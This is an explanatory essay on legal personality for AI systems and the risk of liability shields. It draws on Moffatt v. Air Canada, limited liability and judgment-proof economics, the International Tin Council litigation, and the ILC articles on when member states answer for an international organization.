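# Separate legal personality for AI and the risk of liability shields

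## What legal personality does, and how it can shield people from liability

An entity has separate legal personality when the law treats it as having its own rights, property and debts, distinct from those of its owners. Companies have this status. Lawmakers and scholars have proposed extending it to AI systems, which currently lack it, or to companies that an AI system would run. Such an entity could own money, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. The worry is that the people who build, own or deploy the AI could leave its debts with an entity that cannot pay them.

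British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, considered a crude version of the idea in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, a passenger who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price, and then learned that the airline did not allow claims after the trip.

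Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The description of the chatbot as a separate legal entity is Rivers's reading of the defence, and the airline may never have put it that way.

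Rivers rejected the argument in a few sentences, reasoning that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that the company is responsible for everything on the site, whether a customer reads it on a static page or in a chatbot's reply. That left a routine claim for negligent misrepresentation, which makes a seller liable if it carelessly misinforms a customer who reasonably relies on the mistake. Rivers saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of the website against another, and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and tribunal fees.

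The case carries little weight as precedent. It was a small claim between a passenger without a lawyer and an airline represented by an employee, and nobody argued the personality point at length. But the airline's defence had a flaw that matters for every proposal to make AI systems legal persons. A human call-centre worker is also a separate legal person, yet the employer is generally liable when that worker carelessly misinforms a customer on the job. Even if the chatbot had been a legal person, the airline would still have needed a rule cutting off its own responsibility for what the chatbot did.

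### Personality, entity shielding and limited liability

According to Kurki's *Legal Personhood* (2023), lawyers most often use "legal person" to mean a being that holds rights or duties, or at least can hold rights. They disagree about the details; some definitions, for instance, require both rights and duties, which has the awkward result that infants are not legal persons. For questions of debt and compensation, the useful part of the concept is that a legal person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

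Human beings are natural persons. Companies and states are artificial persons, and so are many bodies that states set up together, such as the International Tin Council, whose creditors tried and failed to collect from its member states. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) write in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that the law recognizes human beings as persons because of what they are, whereas it creates artificial persons by its own act. A legislature that creates an artificial person can also decide what comes with the status. People tend to assume instead that personality brings all of company law with it, which causes much of the confusion about AI entities.

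*Law and the Rise of the Firm* (Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire, 2006) distinguishes the legal rules that are bundled together in a company. Suppose the owner of a delivery company also has a house. Because the company is a separate legal person, it owns its vans and owes its fuel bill in its own name. If the owner falls behind on a personal loan, a rule the paper calls entity shielding stops the lender from seizing the vans, or at least makes the lender wait until the company's own creditors have been paid. Limited liability works in the other direction. If the company cannot pay for its fuel, the supplier cannot take the house, and the owner loses at most what they put into the company.

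Entity shielding helps someone the company injures, because it reserves the vans for people with claims against the company, while limited liability hurts that person by putting the house out of reach. Hansmann and colleagues think entity shielding is more important, both economically and historically. They argue that firms have prospered without limited liability, but that hardly any significant firm in modern times has lacked entity shielding.

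General partnerships are a common example of a business whose owners remain liable for its debts. A partnership's assets go first to the partnership's creditors, and if those assets run out, the partners must pay the rest themselves. Since 1978, American law has let the partnership's creditors pursue the partners' personal property on an equal footing with the partners' personal creditors. In an earlier article on business entities, Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire described the partners' personal liability as the basis of a partnership's creditworthiness.

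A corporation can have separate legal personality without limited liability in its modern form, as California business corporations did from 1849 to 1931. Their shareholders were liable for the corporation's debts in proportion to their holdings, so someone with a tenth of the shares was liable for a tenth of the debt. These corporations are a clearer example than partnerships, because lawyers have long argued over whether a partnership is a full legal entity. A legislature could do the same with an AI entity by letting it own property and sign contracts while making its owners pay any debts it cannot pay.

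Owners can also get much of the protection of limited liability by contract, without any statute. Before English law made limited liability the default, many English joint stock companies wrote clauses into their contracts in which creditors gave up any claim on the owners' personal assets. But Hansmann and colleagues point out that this works only with people who sign contracts, not with someone hit by the company's van. They see reason to doubt that limited liability towards accident victims, which has to come from the law, is efficient.

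### Other ways to reach the people behind an entity

Limited liability protects an entity's members from its debts, but it does not protect anyone from liability for their own wrongs. An owner who drives the company's van carelessly is liable as the driver. The same goes for a developer that releases an AI system without reasonable testing, or a deployer that uses it for something it is plainly unfit to do. This direct liability exists whether or not an entity is also liable.

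A person may also have to pay for somebody else's wrong. Employers are vicariously liable for what employees do in the course of their work, even if the employer was not careless. Product liability makes the producer of a defective product pay for the injuries it causes. Banks often ask the owner of a small company for a guarantee, which is a promise to pay another's debt. A court can also set aside the entity's separateness and make a member pay, which lawyers call veil piercing.

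The fullest recent account of how these rules apply to AI is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues). The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes legal statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued it in July 2026 as its final statement on the subject. The statement covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately. It does not bind the courts, though judges will probably consult it. According to the law firm Freshfields, its premise is that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot itself be liable, so someone else must be liable.

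According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a party can be vicariously liable under English law only for another legal person who is itself liable. An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for it. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI negligently. Some duties also stay with whoever owes them, no matter who or what does the work. For example, a hospital must treat its patients safely, and an employer must provide a safe system of work. If AI causes the harm that such a duty exists to prevent, the hospital or employer is likely to be liable even if its decision to use AI was sensible.

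Legal personality for AI could also increase a business's liability. If AI systems became persons and courts treated them like employees, the businesses using them might face vicarious liability that English law currently rules out. That would depend on how the legislature wrote the rules.

Each of these routes has limits. Negligence requires proof that someone was careless, so a developer that took every reasonable precaution owes nothing, even to a person its system badly injured. When nobody can explain why the system acted as it did, proving carelessness takes experts and money. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), a report from a society for technology lawyers, lists product liability among the existing remedies. But strict product liability, which needs no proof of fault, typically covers AI in England only when it comes inside a physical product.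 A victim who cannot recover by any of these routes can claim only against the entity and recover only from its assets.

### The judgment-proof problem

A party is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court awards. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how such a party behaves before any accident. The party treats liability above its assets as equal to its assets. To someone with $30,000, a judgment for $100,000 is no worse than one for $30,000, because either one takes everything.

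Suppose an entity holds $1 million and runs an AI system with a 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm. A $50,000 precaution would eliminate the risk. Suppose also that the entity must pay for any harm it causes, even if it was not careless, and that its owner has limited liability and chooses whatever gives the best financial result on average.

A 1% chance of $10 million in harm is an expected loss of $100,000, so it is worth spending $50,000 to avoid it. But the owner can lose only the entity's $1 million, which makes the owner's expected loss $10,000. By skipping the precaution, the owner comes out $40,000 ahead on average. The potential victims are $90,000 worse off on average, because if the accident happens they collect only $1 million of their $10 million loss.

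Even an owner with $50 million in other investments would make the same choice, since limited liability keeps that money out of the victims' reach. Without limited liability, that owner would face the full $100,000 of expected loss and would buy the precaution. An owner with limited liability would also buy it if the entity had more than $5 million in assets, because 1% of those assets would then exceed $50,000.

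Shavell found that the problem is less severe when liability depends on negligence. Under strict liability, the injurer pays regardless of fault, so taking care only lowers the odds of having to pay. A party that takes proper care under a negligence rule avoids liability altogether, which gives it a stronger incentive to take care. Suppose the $50,000 precaution cut the risk from 1% to 0.2% instead of removing it. The owner would want it under strict liability only if the entity held at least a little over $6 million, while $5 million would still be enough under negligence. With $1 million, the owner would skip the precaution under either rule.

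The same logic applies to the decision to enter a risky business. Shavell's example is a utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The logic also applies to insurance. A fair premium for full cover against the $10 million accident would be $100,000, but $90,000 of that would pay for losses the owner would not otherwise bear, so the owner has little reason to insure voluntarily.

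Creditors who deal with the entity by contract can protect themselves against much of this. A bank can look at the accounts, charge more interest, take collateral or insist on the owner's guarantee. An involuntary creditor, such as a pedestrian whom the entity's delivery robot knocks down, can do none of these things and usually has never heard of the entity before the accident. Some people who do have a contract are also poorly placed to protect themselves. Moffatt, for example, had a contract with Air Canada but no realistic chance to bargain over its terms. *Limited liability and multinational enterprises* (Muchlinski, 2010) describes how corporate groups can exploit the difference between voluntary and involuntary creditors by placing a separate company between the group's controller and the people it might injure. This shifts risk onto involuntary creditors even though the group as a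 whole is better able to bear it.

The usual defence of limited liability is that companies need it to raise capital. Hansmann and Kraakman reported that view in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), while arguing against limited liability for torts. The defence has some merit for large public companies. Few people would buy shares in one if every accident put their savings at risk, and such a company also has a business worth preserving, along with insurers and lenders who monitor it. The defence is much weaker for an entity that has one owner and no outside investors and runs a single AI agent.

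### Three arrangements for an AI system

"AI personhood" can refer to different legal arrangements. The most radical is to make the AI system itself a legal person, with its own assets and debts. Someone would have to put money into it before a claimant could collect on a judgment against it. If Air Canada's chatbot had been such a person, with no money and no rule making the airline liable for it, Moffatt could have won the same C$650.88 and collected none of it.

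A more conventional arrangement is for an AI system to manage a company. The company is the legal person, and the AI makes the decisions that human directors or managers would otherwise make. The company pays its debts from its own property, and its owners have limited liability if the statute grants it. This arrangement is easier to bring about because the AI does not need legal personality. Having an AI manager makes little difference to the judgment-proof problem, except that the company may need few employees and little property, and so may have very little for a victim to collect.

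In the remaining arrangement, which is the one current law assumes, an ordinary company uses AI as a tool. Alexander and colleagues report that AI systems are legally objects, not holders of rights and duties, everywhere the law has settled the question. When an object causes harm, the law normally traces responsibility to a person, as it does with defective goods and owned animals, or treats the harm as an act of God for which nobody is liable. Air Canada's chatbot fit this approach easily because the airline ran the website and could correct it. Alexander and colleagues argue that the approach works best when people control the object and can predict what it will do. They accept that courts may be able to handle today's difficult liability cases this way, but expect the approach to come under strain as AI systems become more autonomous.

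## The International Tin Council: when member states did not pay

The International Tin Council was an organization of governments that tried to keep the world price of tin stable. In October 1985 it ran out of money, owing hundreds of millions of pounds to banks and metal brokers. Its members included Britain, West Germany and Japan, which could easily have covered the debts. The creditors sued the members in London and lost at every level, because the Council was a separate legal person and the debts were its own. In 2017 three scholars cited the case to warn that people could avoid liability in the same way if robots were made legal persons.

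### How the Council ran up its debts

Governments created the Council by a treaty that took effect in 1956, and kept it going through five more treaties. It had 24 members under the last of these, the Sixth International Tin Agreement, which applied from 1982. *Conduct Unbecoming* (Mallory, 1990), a history of the collapse, counts only 22 because it leaves out Finland and treats Belgium and Luxembourg as one. The defendants in the Court of Appeal's *J.H. Rayner (Mincing Lane) Ltd. v. Department of Trade and Industry* (1988) were 23 states and the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union.

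The Council set a floor and a ceiling for the tin price. A manager in London ran a buffer stock, a store of tin and cash used to keep the price within that range. When the price fell to the floor, the manager had to buy tin until the price recovered or the money ran out, unless the Council ordered otherwise. When the price reached the ceiling, the manager sold tin. The Council could also limit how much tin its producing members exported.

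This can work when low prices are temporary, since the manager buys at low prices and sells later at higher ones. In the early 1980s, prices stayed low. Tin consumption fell to 85% of production in 1981, but the Council still raised its price band. Brazil, which had never joined, was expanding its output, and Bolivia had left. According to Mallory, the share of world production under the Council's control fell from 74% in 1980 to 52% in 1984. When members cut their exports, outsiders and smugglers filled much of the gap.

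The Council had far too little money to keep buying tin for long. The treaty provided for a stock of 50,000 tonnes, with members paying for 30,000 and loans covering the rest. According to a government answer in Hansard (1985), the record of debates in the British Parliament, members' initial contributions were worth about £139 million, equivalent to only 19,666 tonnes at £7,084 a tonne. Yet the manager bought more than 51,000 tonnes in 1982 alone.

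The difference came from bank loans secured on tin and from futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price on a later date. Futures let the Council hold up the price with much less cash. Buying pushed up the tin price, which made the Council's existing tin look more valuable, and this apparent wealth supported more buying.

Exchange rates caused the Council's final collapse. It set its prices in Malaysian ringgits, which followed the US dollar, but borrowed and traded in pounds. As the dollar rose, the floor price went from about £7,000 a tonne in July 1982 to more than £10,000 in early 1985. When the pound recovered that spring, the price of tin in pounds dropped, and so did the value of the banks' security. The banks asked for more tin than the Council could provide.

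Canada wanted to lower the floor price. Malaysia opposed the change and could block it alone, because major decisions needed two-thirds of the producers' votes and two-thirds of the consumers' votes. In May 1985 the Council's executive chairman warned members in writing that a market collapse would leave debts greater than the value of the tin, which they would have to pay. Producing countries discussed contributing £60 million that autumn, but the money never arrived. On 24 October, after the banks froze the Council's credit, the manager telephoned the London Metal Exchange to say that the buffer stock had no more funds.

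Figures for the debt vary with what they include. The Council's auditors put its gross liabilities at £897 million, about a third owed to 16 financial institutions and the rest to brokers. A British minister put its gross commitments at more than £800 million (Hansard, 1986). Neither figure subtracts the value of the tin that creditors held as security or had yet to deliver. By 1989 the creditors were claiming £513 million, which is a better guide to what was at stake in the litigation.

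The creditors offered the members a way to cap their losses. A new company would take over the Council's tin and debts and sell the tin over three years, with £200 million from governments and £70 million from the brokers and banks. Britain offered £50 million, and most members eventually gave conditional support to a later version of the plan. Indonesia and Thailand vetoed it in March 1986. Indonesia objected to its £15 million share of the cost.

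### Looking for someone to pay

The Council itself was hard to sue. Under a British order of 1972, it had immunity in the English courts unless it had waived it or the creditor was enforcing an arbitration award. Standard Chartered Bank had a waiver in its loan agreement. In spring 1986 the bank and two brokers settled with the Council and took what free tin and cash it still had. Other brokers went to arbitration and won, but by then the Council had almost nothing left. J.H. Rayner, a broker with an unpaid award of about £16 million, sued the members instead.

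Six banks also sued the members. Five of the banks could not overcome the Council's immunity because their loan contracts had no arbitration clause, although Britain's agreement with the Council called for one.

Some creditors tried to recover money from the members through the Council. Amalgamated Metal Trading, a broker, asked the High Court to wind up the Council as an unregistered company. A liquidator would have claimed contributions from the members on the Council's behalf. Mr Justice Millett refused in January 1987, and the Court of Appeal dismissed the broker's appeal in *In re International Tin Council* (1988). The judges did not think the winding-up rules in the Companies Act applied to an organization that states had created by treaty.

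Maclaine Watson, another broker with an unpaid award, asked the court to appoint a receiver, who collects a debtor's property for a creditor. The property here was a legal claim that the broker said the Council had against its members. It argued that the Council had bought tin at the members' request, and that anyone who incurs a debt at another's request is entitled to repayment. The receiver would enforce this claim in the Council's name, so the broker would not have to show that the members owed creditors anything directly.

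The judges replied that a right to repayment of this kind rests on an implied contract. A court cannot imply a contract without looking at what the parties agreed, which here was a treaty that an English court had no power to enforce. Millett said that if the treaty gave the Council no claim on its members, it had no claim, and there was no reason to look for one elsewhere.

The creditors had more success finding out what the Council owned. A court ordered it to disclose its assets, and in 1988 it admitted that members, mainly Nigeria and Zaire, still owed it £5.7 million.

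Creditors also tried to hold the members directly liable, accusing them of misrepresenting the Council's finances and trading fraudulently. Mallory reports that Mr Justice Evans threw out the claim in February 1989. He found that the members owed the creditors no duty of care, so the negligence claim failed. The fraud claim failed because English law required a written statement from the defendant before it could be liable for lying about someone's creditworthiness, and no member had made one.

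### Why the members were not liable

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the direct claims on the Council's debts in *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd. v. Australia* (1989). All five judges found for the member states. Lawyers usually call the case *J.H. Rayner v. Department of Trade and Industry*, after another appeal in the same hearing.

The outcome depended on the 1972 Order. The treaty required the Council to have legal personality, but in English law it had none until domestic legislation provided it. Article 5 of the Order did this in one sentence: "the Council shall have the legal capacities of a body corporate." A body corporate is a company or something like one. The Order did not specify whether members would owe the Council's debts.

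The creditors mainly argued that the Council was not a separate entity. The Order gave the Council the capacities of a corporation but did not incorporate it. On this view, "International Tin Council" was just a name under which 24 members traded together, and each was liable for all of the debts.

Lord Oliver, who gave the longest judgment, could not see why Parliament would grant such wide capacities if there was no separate legal person to use them. States can already make contracts and trade under a shared name, so on the creditors' reading the Order would have achieved very little. That reading would also have put Britain in breach of its promise to give the Council legal personality. He also saw a good reason not to incorporate the Council in the usual way, since that would have placed an organization of sovereign states under the company law of one of them.

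The creditors' fallback argument was that the Council existed as a legal person but its members were liable alongside it. They pointed out that such entities are possible. A Scottish partnership is a legal person, and its partners still owe its debts. English joint stock companies worked in a similar way under an Act of 1844.

Lord Oliver agreed that Parliament could create an entity of this type, but found no sign that it had. Under English law, only the parties to a contract are liable on it, and only the Council had made these contracts. The 1844 Act counted against the creditors, because Parliament had needed an express provision to make shareholders pay.

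The banks relied mainly on international law. They argued that states which set up an organization to trade are liable for its debts unless the treaty clearly excludes liability. English courts already use foreign law to decide whether the members of a foreign company owe its debts, and the banks said courts should likewise use international law for the members of an international organization. Lord Oliver admitted that this approach had at first seemed workable.

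The main obstacle was constitutional. In Britain the government makes treaties, but only Parliament can change the law. If courts enforced rights that came from a treaty alone, ministers could change the law by signing one. A private creditor therefore cannot sue on an unincorporated treaty, meaning one that Parliament has not enacted. Lord Oliver said that even if the members had promised in the treaty to pay all the Council's debts, an English court could not have enforced the promise without legislation.

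Lord Oliver also doubted that the supposed international rule existed. The writings in its favour had appeared only after the Council's affairs reached the courts in 1986, and their authors had not settled how members would share the debt. Sixteen treaties for other organizations expressly excluded members' liability, which might suggest that members are otherwise liable, but a great many similar treaties had no such clause. (International lawyers later drafted rules on when members answer for an organization.)

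The tin treaty was not much help to the creditors either. Its drafters assumed that tin sales would cover any buffer stock debts and did not provide for a shortfall. Members that gave guarantees were liable only to the Council, and only up to the amount guaranteed.

Lord Templeman also worried that the only effective remedy in England would have been against Britain, which would have had to pay every creditor in full and then seek the other members' shares from them. Some of them would probably have denied owing anything.

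Finally, the brokers argued that the Council had bought tin as the members' agent, which would have made the members the real buyers. They relied on how the treaty set up the Council, and did not try to prove in these appeals that any member had told the manager to buy on its behalf. They were therefore asking the court to interpret the treaty again. Their argument also conflicted with *Salomon v. Salomon* (1897), the leading English case on company personality, in which the House of Lords had refused to treat a company as its shareholders' agent. The brokers' standard contract weakened the argument further, because it described both sides as principals, acting for themselves.

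### The dissent and the settlement

The creditors had come closer to winning in the Court of Appeal. All three judges agreed that the Council was a separate legal person, but they disagreed about international law. Lord Justice Ralph Gibson thought, as the House of Lords later did, that the court could not use the treaty to decide whether the members were liable. Lord Justice Kerr was willing to read the treaty, but found nothing to suggest that the members had meant to be liable.

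Lord Justice Nourse dissented and would have made the members pay any debts the Council did not pay. Their liability would have been unlimited, joint and several, so a creditor could have collected the whole debt from any one of them. Nourse reasoned that in international law an organization's separate personality does not by itself end its members' liability, and that the 1972 Order had brought this rule into English law. The House of Lords rejected that reasoning, but the dissent is useful for thinking about AI entities because Nourse accepted the Council's separate personality and still would have held its members liable.

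Some of the judges who ruled for the members disliked the result. Lord Griffiths thought the creditors had suffered "a grave injustice" and that the governments ought to pay in proportion to their contributions to the buffer stock, but he saw no way for an English court to order it. The Court of Appeal had described the members as "at least morally obliged" to provide the Council with funds.

Two months after the House of Lords ruled, the member states agreed to settle with the creditors for £182.5 million, without admitting liability. The money was payable on 30 March 1990, according to Hansard (1990). Britain contributed up to £31.79 million, or about 17% of the total, although a minister had earlier put its share of the Council's costs under the treaty at 4%. Mallory says that the settlement met about 40% of the creditors' claims, but it was about 36% of the £513 million they were claiming.

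### How far the comparison with AI entities holds

A business could set up an AI entity, put in a little money, and let it trade until it owes far more than it has. This would clearly resemble the Tin Council case, although several things that mattered in that case would be different.

The comparison is weakest on who created the entity. States created the Council by treaty, whereas an AI entity would presumably get its personality from an ordinary statute. Courts can enforce a statute, so the reasoning about unincorporated treaties that badly damaged the creditors' case would not apply. If the statute required owners to pay what the entity could not, victims could rely on it. The legislature could also apply ordinary winding-up rules to the entity, which would let a liquidator collect any capital the owner had promised but not paid.

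The Council's members were governments that faced diplomatic pressure and had reputations to protect, and they paid £182.5 million to settle even though no court had ordered them to. The owner of a small AI entity may have no such reason to settle.

Control was much more diffuse in the Council than it would be in an AI entity with one owner. No single government ran the Council, its staff could not take instructions from individual members, and members received only edited reports that were months out of date. The owner of an AI entity, by contrast, might choose the system, set its goals and be able to switch it off.

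That makes it fairer to make the owner pay, but it might not help a creditor in court. When the tin brokers argued that the members directed the Council, the judges replied that shareholders control companies too. A court that followed them would not treat an AI entity as its owner's agent just because the owner controlled it. That reasoning would not apply if a creditor had evidence that the owner had expressly authorized the entity to contract on the owner's behalf, but the House of Lords did not rule on a claim of that kind.

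The buffer stock manager is probably the closest parallel to an AI agent in this case. The manager had a standing instruction to buy whenever the price was too low, and kept buying until the credit ran out. The Council could have ordered the manager to stop, but its members could not agree to do so.

The claimants in the tin case were all professionals who had chosen to deal with the Council. The banks had taken tin worth 125% of their loans as security. In February 1984 the Bank of England had told the London Metal Exchange not to assume that any government would step in if the manager ran out of money, and a few brokers later turned the Council's business away. Lord Templeman had little sympathy for the rest, reasoning that traders had known since *Salomon* that they dealt with a corporation at their own risk unless they obtained guarantees or adequate security.

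Nobody could say that to a pedestrian knocked down by an AI entity's delivery robot. But the central rule in the House of Lords decision, that only the parties to a contract are liable on it, would not apply to the pedestrian, because an accident victim does not sue on a contract. The case is therefore less relevant to accident victims than the comparison suggests. Still, a victim with no other claim against the owner would have a claim only against the AI entity, just as the tin creditors had a claim only against the Council.

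The Council's immunity mattered less than it might seem, because the brokers with arbitration awards got past it and still found very little to collect. It did stop most of the six banks from suing the Council, and Lord Bruce of Donington complained in Hansard (1986) that it had divided the creditors into three kinds.

Most of the member states claimed immunity of their own. According to Mallory, the Court of Appeal thought this immunity would not have protected them in a commercial dispute, and the House of Lords did not need to decide the question. An AI entity would have no immunity unless a legislature granted it. Its creditors would get a judgment more easily than the tin creditors did, but would find it no easier to get paid if the entity had no money.

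Separate legal personality made the Council the party to the contracts, which defeated the argument that the members had been trading under a shared name. Personality alone did not settle whether the members were liable for the Council's debts. The creditors needed a rule that made the members pay, and the House of Lords could not find one that it had the power to apply. Lord Templeman noted that Parliament could have imposed liability on the members, with or without a limit. California's legislature imposed similar liability when it created corporations whose shareholders owed a share of the debts.

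The members won even though the 1972 Order contained no words limiting their liability. After the tin collapse, the parties to the international rubber agreement added a clause limiting each member's liability to its contributions, rather than rely on silence. A legislature that wanted the owners of an AI entity to be liable for its debts would have to say so just as explicitly. If it let AI systems make contracts in their own name without mentioning their owners, an English court would probably hold that the owners owed nothing on those contracts.

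## The International Law Commission's rules on when members answer for an organization

The tin creditors lost partly because they could not show the House of Lords an established international rule that made member states pay. In 2002 the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts under the UN General Assembly, took up the related question of when a state is responsible for a wrong that an organization commits. The Commission's *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, with commentaries* (2011) deals mostly with organizations themselves, but Articles 58 to 62 cover the responsibility of states.

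The Articles apply to organizations that have their own legal personality under international law. They cover only internationally wrongful acts, meaning breaches of obligations under international law, such as those in a treaty. English law governs whether someone must pay a bill under an English contract, so the Articles would not have given the tin brokers a claim for their unpaid awards.

### The status of the Articles

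The Articles are not a treaty. The General Assembly took note of them in 2011 and commended them to governments, but left their future open, according to *Responsibility of international organizations*, a page kept by the Sixth Committee, the Assembly's legal committee. A rule in the Articles can still bind states if it matches customary law, which grows out of what states regularly do and accept as law. But the International Law Commission acknowledged that several of the Articles rest on limited practice and so are closer to proposed law than to a record of existing law. It added that the Articles do not necessarily have the same authority yet as its 2001 articles on the responsibility of states.

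Governments have not agreed on whether to turn the Articles into a treaty. The United Nations' *Addressing Responsibility of International Organizations, Sixth Committee Speakers Argue over Codifying Draft* describes a debate in October 2023 in which Iran, Mexico, Colombia and Cuba favoured a treaty. The Nordic countries and the Netherlands thought it was too early for one, Singapore and Britain opposed it, and the United States suggested dropping the subject from the agenda. Several speakers wanted states to settle the future of the 2001 articles first, and the Sixth Committee set up a working group on those in October 2025. After the 2023 debate, the Assembly asked for more information on practice and put the Articles on the provisional agenda for its 2026 session.

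The Commission has since worked on how people can bring claims against organizations, and it adopted draft guidelines on first reading on 29 May 2026, according to the University of Vienna's *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties* (2026). Fife's *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties* (2026), a statement by the chair of the Commission's drafting committee, explains that states are to respect an organization's immunity, and the organization should in turn give private parties another way to settle disputes, such as arbitration. That would have helped the banks whose claims were blocked by the Tin Council's immunity, but not the brokers, who already had awards they could not collect.

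### When a state is responsible

Article 58 covers aid or assistance. Suppose a state lends aircraft to an organization's military mission, knowing that the mission will use them to bomb a hospital. The state is responsible for giving that help if the bombing would also have been unlawful had the state done it. But a member state does not become responsible under this article merely by acting within the organization's rules, for instance by voting for the mission's budget.

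The International Law Commission admits that this line is sometimes hard to draw, and expects the size of the membership and the nature of the state's involvement to decide most borderline cases. A member state is also responsible under the 2001 articles if the vote it casts is itself a breach of the state's obligations.

Article 59 applies when a state directs and controls the organization in committing the wrong. In the same example, the state's generals might choose the hospital as a target and give the pilots their orders. The state is then responsible for the bombing itself, whereas under Article 58 it is responsible only for its help. The other conditions are the same, including the protection for members that simply take part in the organization's decisions.

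Article 60 concerns coercion. For example, the country where an organization has its headquarters might threaten to expel the organization's staff unless it hands over a refugee it has a duty to protect. The country is responsible if it knows the circumstances and if, without the threat, the handover would have been a wrongful act by the organization. This holds even if the country itself had no duty to protect the refugee. The article contains no exception for members acting within the organization's rules, because the Commission thought it highly unlikely that a member could coerce an organization and still comply with them.

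Article 61 deals with a member that uses an organization to get around its own obligations. Suppose a state has promised its neighbour not to restrict imports. The state also belongs to a regional organization that sets trade rules and has made no such promise. If the state gets the organization to impose the restriction, the state is responsible, even though the organization has done nothing wrong.

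A state is responsible under this article only if the organization has powers in the area that the state's obligation covers, the state causes the organization's act, and the act would have breached the obligation if the state had done it. The word "circumvents" also implies an intention to avoid the obligation, so the article does not make a state responsible for a result it did not intend.

Article 61 is the rule closest to the worry about liability shields. The Commission describes it as covering a state that "avails itself of the separate legal personality" of an organization, and cites three decisions of the European Court of Human Rights in support. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), which concerned employment claims against the European Space Agency, the court said that states could not escape their human rights obligations by giving powers and immunities to an organization.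 The court took a similar view in *Bosphorus v. Ireland* (2005), after Ireland detained a leased aircraft under a European Community regulation, and in *Gasparini v. Italy and Belgium* (2009), which concerned NATO employees.

The states won all three cases. In *Bosphorus*, for example, the court found that the European Community protected the relevant rights at least as well as the human rights convention did. The decisions are good authority for the principle, but no court used it in these cases to make a member pay.

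Article 62 makes a member responsible if it has accepted responsibility towards the injured party, or has led the injured party to rely on its responsibility. For example, a founding treaty could provide that members will compensate outsiders whom the organization injures. Acceptance can be express or implied, and can come before or after the wrong. But a promise to the organization is not enough. The Tin Council's members had given it such guarantees, but these did not help the brokers.

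An outsider can rely on members even if they did not intend to bind themselves. The members need only lead the outsider reasonably to assume that they will step in if the organization cannot pay. One suggestion is that outsiders have more reason to assume this when an organization has few members, though the Commission would weigh that along with everything else. The Commission does not presume that outsiders can rely on members, and only the members that accepted responsibility or led the outsider to rely on them become responsible.

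The Commission's example is the arbitration that Westland Helicopters, a British manufacturer, brought over a contract with the Arab Organization for Industrialization. Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had founded the organization in 1975 to build an arms industry. The three Gulf states withdrew after Egypt made peace with Israel, and Westland brought claims against all four states as well as the organization. In 1984 the arbitrators held that they had jurisdiction over the states. Egypt challenged that award in the Swiss courts, which set it aside for Egypt, and Switzerland's highest court upheld that decision in 1988.

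The International Law Commission quotes a later award, from July 1991. The arbitrators found that the circumstances had invited outsiders to trust in the organization's ability to meet its commitments "because of the constant support of the member States". This is rather weak support for Article 62, because trusting that an organization will have enough money is different from trusting that its members will pay if it does not, and because the dispute was about a commercial contract.

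### Why membership is not enough

Article 62 lists cases in which members are responsible for an organization's wrongful acts. It contains no general rule that members are not responsible in other cases, but the International Law Commission thought such a rule was "clearly implied". In principle, an organization with separate legal personality is solely responsible for its wrongful acts, and the Commission found no practice showing that members must pay an injured party when the organization cannot.

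The Commission had asked governments about this in 2006. More than a dozen thought that members had no such duty, and the Netherlands saw "no basis" for one. The International Monetary Fund and the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons agreed. Germany had already argued in several international cases that membership alone does not make a state responsible for an organization's acts. The Commission also cited the majority judgments in the tin litigation, but noted that those disputes concerned private contracts.

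These governments were giving opinions on their own liability, so their agreement is unsurprising. It still matters legally because international custom depends largely on what states do and accept. The Institut de Droit International, an association of international lawyers, had less at stake. In its 1995 Lisbon resolution, it took the position that no general rule makes states liable for an organization's obligations solely because they are members, whether alongside the organization or after it.

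The Institut's resolution also lists exceptions, some of which go beyond Article 62. Under the resolution, members' liability depends first on the organization's own rules. Members may also be liable under a general principle of law, such as the rule against abusing rights, or because they gave an undertaking to the outsider. The last exception applies where the organization acted as a state's agent "in law or in fact". The tin brokers had argued agency without success. The Commission would handle an agency case under its 2001 articles.

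A member's responsibility under Article 62 is presumed to be subsidiary, meaning that it supplements the organization's own responsibility. Under joint and several responsibility, by contrast, the injured party could collect everything from the member straight away. The International Law Commission reasoned that members answer for an organization only in exceptional cases, so a member that accepts responsibility probably means to accept only subsidiary responsibility. An injured party can rebut the presumption, for instance by pointing to a treaty in which the members accepted joint and several responsibility.

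Article 40 covers how an organization gets the money to compensate an injured party. The organization must take all appropriate measures under its rules to get its members to provide the money, and members must do whatever those rules require to make payment possible. The Commission saw the provision on members as little more than a reminder, since it adds nothing to what the rules already require. The rules may imply a duty to fund the organization, as Judge Fitzmaurice thought the UN Charter did. But members do not owe that duty to the injured party, who still depends on the organization to pay.

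### The case for wider liability

Some governments that accepted the general rule wanted exceptions. Argentina asked the Commission to consider whether justice and equity called for any. Iran thought that, when an organization cannot pay, the members whose decision-making role or position had contributed to the harm should bear most of the responsibility. Belarus suggested a special scheme of subsidiary liability for organizations whose work involves dangerous resources.

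Shavell's judgment-proof problem provides a good economic argument for the Belarusian proposal, since members liable for the shortfall would have a reason to fund the organization properly or insure it. The Iranian proposal is fairer between members, because a state that voted against the harmful decision would pay less than one that pushed it through. But it would be harder to apply, since an outsider would have to find out who had decided what.

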